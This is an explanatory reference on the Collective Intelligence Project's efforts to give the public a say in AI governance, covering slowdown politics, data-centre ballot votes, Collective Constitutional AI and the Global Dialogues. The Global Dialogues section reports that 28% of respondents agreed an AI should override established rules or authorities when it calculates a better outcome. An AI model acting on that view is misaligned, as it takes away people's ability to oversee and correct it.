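In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. But the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, but hunters who don't trust the others will settle for a hare.

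Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff from slowing down is 4*p*, so it should slow down if *p* is greater than one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so trusting the rival would give a country no reason to slow down.

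Landemore and Tang think countries can build trust through verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Outside evaluators could check what happens inside the AI companies, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. This makes an independent assembly appealing.

The proposal depends on governments preferring a shared slowdown to a lead. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this may want the lead for its own sake, which would make the situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

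Good participation also takes time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore suggests starting with a worldwide consultation through popular chatbots, which might produce draft principles within months. Live online discussions would follow, and then local and national assemblies leading to a global one. Landemore accepts that the chatbot stage would have limited legitimacy, because users may not represent humanity and AI models tend to compress its moral diversity. The faster AI advances, the more heavily people would have to rely on the chatbot consultation, which is a weaker form of participation.

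This reference, not CIP, applies the trilemma to the proposed assembly. If the assembly chose a slower pace, the result would be a slowdown with public approval, which is one of the orderings CIP leaves out. CIP's founders could accept that result, but the assembly would have settled the conflict between progress and safety by choosing safety over progress.

Americans, at least, might well choose to slow down. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or companies should slow down or stop. The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University, which asked about powerful AI systems and whether companies should wait "until their safety can be evaluated". The lowest came from CBS News and YouGov, which asked about the speed of research without mentioning safety. In that poll, 37% preferred the current pace. The wording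 may explain some of the difference. Polls also record people's immediate opinions, which could change after several days of discussion in an assembly.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, some Americans had a more direct chance to slow progress, by voting to restrict the construction of data centres. CNBC counted 41 such local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, as Stanciuc reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

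*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development and that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Opponents complained about utility bills, water depletion and air pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control to these concerns.

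Voters were not asked about CIP's trilemma, so applying it here is again this reference's own interpretation. The votes look like shared stagnation, because people took part directly and chose to block buildings that AI companies need, but people can object to higher bills and dirtier air without being hostile to technology. Pollution that falls on one town while the benefits go elsewhere is arguably a "disproportionate risk", so many voters may have been defending safety as well.

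The effect on progress is also uncertain. A developer that loses in one town may build in another, although that becomes harder as more towns refuse. Organisers probably put these measures on the ballot where opposition was already strong, so the 77% is a poor guide to how the whole country would vote.

A yes-or-no ballot also leaves little room for compromise. Residents might have accepted a data centre if its owner had paid for new power lines and used less water, but the ballot did not let them set those conditions. A process that let them negotiate might have led to more construction with less burden on residents, as CIP would hope, or it might have led to the same refusals. Mahoney describes how Black environmental activists have long demanded a say in whether polluting facilities come to their communities at all, and a real say must include the power to refuse.

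## What happened when CIP tried to serve all three goals?

Most of CIP's own projects have not given the public the power to refuse. People said what they wanted from AI, and a company or a government decided what to do. In the best-documented case, an AI company added one principle to the rules for its models. CIP has also done far more to find out what people want than to build the new kinds of company it promised in 2023.

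### Collective Constitutional AI

Collective Constitutional AI, which CIP ran with Anthropic in 2023, is the project that comes closest to testing all three goals. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. A small group of developers had chosen these, borrowing some from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. CIP and Anthropic wanted to see what would change if ordinary Americans chose the principles.

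For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the company's tools didn't track it. They also excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. The sample therefore left out some of the people who have the least influence over AI.

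Participants used a version of Polis, the online tool from Taiwan's experiments. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

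The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. The groups had 708 and 386 members, which adds up to more than 1,002, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement. About three-quarters of all participants would support it, but the researchers would leave it out because its score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, below the cut-off of 0.723.

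This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which calls the process promising but also a kind of majority rule. The smaller group could block a statement that the larger one liked, but fifty people with an unusual need, scattered across both groups, could not.

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's. The public's constitution emphasised objectivity and access for disabled people more, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad.

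Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The data, the settings and even the random seeds were the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |
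| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The bias test uses questions that omit the information needed to answer them, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The nine dimensions include age, gender, race and disability. Bias decreased comparatively more on the disability dimension, which fits the public's emphasis on access.

The result on harm is harder to interpret. The public's model scored 22 points lower under the Elo rating system used in chess, in which a lead of that size means winning about 53% of comparisons, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Huang and colleagues call this score harmlessness in their text, which would make the public's model slightly worse, but harmfulness in their table of results, which would make it slightly better.

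So public input lowered bias and did no measurable damage to capability, but this was an easy test of whether participation conflicts with progress. Both models had the same underlying training, and there was little reason to expect new principles about fairness and politeness to make one worse at arithmetic. Harder tests would be to measure how long the consultation delayed a release, or to ask the public about a capability a company badly wanted to sell. The safety measurements covered stereotypes and unpleasant answers, not the catastrophic risks that worry CIP's technocrats.

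The test of participation was limited too. People voted on statements without discussing them or seeing examples of how a model behaves. The model, rather than the participants, determined which principle took priority when two conflicted.

The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. They did find suggestive examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles.

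On questions from opinion surveys, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A model can do what the public asks and still resemble the public less, because people who want an impartial assistant don't necessarily want one that shares their politics.

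### Was Claude 3 based on the public's constitution?

In its March 2024 Roadmap, the Collective Intelligence Project considerably exaggerated its influence when it wrote that the version of Claude released that month "was based on the constitution we created". According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), most of the principles were the ones the company had published in May 2023. Anthropic had added one principle from the public process, telling Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic says this reduced stereotype bias.

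Adding even one principle changed a commercial product, and this is the clearest evidence that CIP's work altered what a laboratory did. But Anthropic chose which principle to add, and it reported no similar addition on objectivity, one of the greatest differences between the public's list and its own.

The list didn't last. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a detailed document that explains what Claude is and how it should behave (Fortune, 2026). According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it. Their advice may have improved the document, but consulting specialists is very different from asking a sample of the public.

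### OpenAI, Taiwan and Britain

CIP calls its public consultations on AI "alignment assemblies". *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) described OpenAI's partnership with CIP to pilot them. Huang later told a conference panel how the partnership began, in a discussion transcribed in The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* CIP had asked OpenAI how it chose the tests it ran on its models and whether the public had any input, and Huang summarized the answer as no.

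The resulting assembly produced a ranked list of the risks from language models that most concerned the American public. The list measured opinions about safety rather than safety itself, and it couldn't include dangers people had never heard of. No known record shows that OpenAI added or dropped a test because of it.

Taiwan's digital ministry had more power to act on what people told it. It held an assembly with CIP on generative AI policy in August 2023. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's annual report, *2024* (2024), the ministry built on CIP's method in a nationwide assembly on information integrity in March 2024. This appears to be the assembly that Tang credits with the rules on scam advertisements. If so, those rules are the strongest policy result connected with CIP.

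CIP influenced the British government by a different route. Its people helped found two teams at the UK AI Safety Institute, one on the effects of AI on society and one on AI and democracy. This gave CIP, but not the public, a role inside a government.

### The Global Dialogues

Collective Constitutional AI consulted only Americans. In 2024 CIP began the Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations. In the pilot, 1,200 people in 68 countries answered forty questions in eight languages.

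CIP says the pilot was 10 to 100 times cheaper than traditional methods. It puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and a global assembly at more than $10 million. CIP doesn't say what the pilot cost, but a tenth of $1 million and a hundredth of $10 million are both $100,000, so it may have cost about that much, or roughly $80 per participant. The comparison doesn't cover quality, and much of the extra money for an assembly goes toward letting people spend days questioning experts and changing their minds.

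In the pilot, over 75% of participants said they would give up significant benefits, including health advances and financial support, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. CIP reports similar answers across regions and demographic groups. Members of the public were choosing a trade-off for themselves, as the whitepaper said they should. But the choice was hypothetical, so while the finding shows that people dislike the idea of one actor controlling AI, it is weaker evidence of what they would actually give up to prevent it.

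In 2025 CIP ran six dialogues with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025). Some answers are uncomfortable for an organisation that wants people to have more control. Among those asked, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. People may fear a monopoly over AI and still think poorly of their local politicians. A society that consults the public may find that some people want to hand decisions to machines, and acting on that input would reduce self-determination.

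CIP has also built Weval, a system that turns the wishes people express in the dialogues into tests of AI models. In one project, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias. This produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with over 70% agreement across the political groups. In another project, CIP and Sri Lankan organisations asked models practical questions about Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied local context.

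The largest effort is Samiksha, an evaluation in India with the data company Karya and Microsoft Research. It includes more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual assessments, on subjects such as health, farming and law. These tests come closer to measuring safety than a survey of people's worries, because they can show whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in a particular language. They also measure whether a model is useful, but not whether technology is advancing faster.

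CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used findings from the dialogues. It also says that its evaluations influenced how laboratories adjusted their models and planned releases. These claims may be true, but CIP doesn't name a model, purchase or rule that changed as a result. Anthropic's disability principle is better evidence, because the company itself confirmed the change and said where it came from.

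### The CI Corporation

The whitepaper's solution combined public input with new institutions, beginning with the "CI Corporation", which would cap investors' returns. With a cap of ten times the investment, for example, someone who put in $1 million could take out no more than $10 million, however successful the company became. The cap would weaken the incentive to take enormous risks for enormous profits, but it would not by itself give the public a vote.

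In February 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project said it wanted to enable "multiple implementations" of new company structures within 18 months, or by August 2024. There is no known record of a CI Corporation or of any company founded on its design, and CIP's review of 2025 doesn't mention the idea.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) did publish papers on the same problems. It dates *Predistribution over Redistribution* to 5 August 2024, almost exactly when the 18 months ended, and *Shared Code* to that October. *Shared Code*, written with Nathan Schneider, explores how AI companies could make their own governance more democratic.

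*Predistribution over Redistribution* criticises the windfall clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if they become extraordinarily rich. Huang argued on the conference panel that a company with profits worth 1% of the world's GDP would have little reason to keep its promise, and that everyone else would depend on its generosity. Huang prefers to spread the gains in advance by giving people training and capital to use AI, letting cities and governments share in the wealth, and encouraging cooperative ownership.

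That is a serious answer to the problem of who benefits, but a paper can't show whether a company with capped returns could raise enough money to compete with ordinary start-ups. CIP planned the corporation partly to find this out, so without it half of the fourth path remains untested.

### Does consultation move any power?

The lack of new institutions matters because a company can consult the public and then do as it likes. Siddarth (2025) now makes much the same point in *AI + Democracy*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI dates to 1 December 2025, where she said public input is "not that helpful for constraints on power".

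Siddarth said democracy is supposed to do three things: reconcile people's values, bring scattered information into decisions, and constrain concentrated power. She thinks public input helps with values and information. It does little to constrain power, because the people consulted usually have no leverage. CIP and its partners ran their projects voluntarily, and no one had to accept the public's answers.

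Huang, by then at Anthropic, reached a similar view. On the panel she called CIP's processes "one-off" and said the important question was how to connect them to power. She suggested starting with democratic governments, since they have a mandate to represent the public.

Some political scientists have a deeper objection to consulting random samples of citizens. They think democratic power comes from lasting groups, such as parties, unions and religious organisations, whose members bargain with one another and can punish a leader who breaks a promise. ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota, brings together churches, Islamic centres and about 500 child-care centres. In 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation even though the majority party held the state senate by only one vote.

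The 1,002 Americans who voted on Claude's principles had no organisation of this kind. If Anthropic removed the disability principle, the voters would have no way to object together, and many might never find out. Disability-rights groups would be in a much better position to complain.

Still, lasting groups mainly represent their own members. Few people belong to a group that bargains over AI, and a random sample can include people no organisation represents. Organised bargaining can also be slow, as it was in the ten-year argument over the kidney algorithm. Samples seem better for learning what people want, while organisations seem better for making sure someone acts on it.

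CIP had recognised part of this problem by 2024. One of the Roadmap's aims for 2030 was to build institutions able to "compel action based on the public interest". By the end of 2025 Siddarth was also proposing personal AI agents to help people choose services, negotiate terms and leave bad providers. CIP had begun testing whether models accurately represent the views of different social groups, which they would need to do before anyone could trust such an agent.

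This is partly a market solution, and it brings CIP closer to the consumer choice its whitepaper found inadequate. A good agent could give a customer more bargaining power against a bank or an AI company, but it would not help non-customers who are harmed.

CIP's main reply to the objection is its plan for 2026. By 2027 it wants several governments and AI laboratories to use the Global Dialogues and Weval when they decide whether to release, buy or restrict a model. Their use in buying decisions is probably the most promising. If an Indian state refused to buy a medical chatbot that failed a test in the local language, the developer would lose money, which would put some pressure on developers to meet the public's priorities. But that pressure would come from the state and would last only as long as officials wanted to apply it.

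Control over releases would be harder to get. A company could ignore the test results or drop out unless a law required it to pass. CIP also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders. These relationships give CIP access to the industry, but they could make it awkward to push for holding back one of those companies' models.

CIP also promised to publish an index of public trust and expectations in 2026. By September, its website listed a "2025 Global Dialogues Index", which may be the promised index. Governments and laboratories are not obliged to act on an index, so its publication is not yet evidence that the plan is working.
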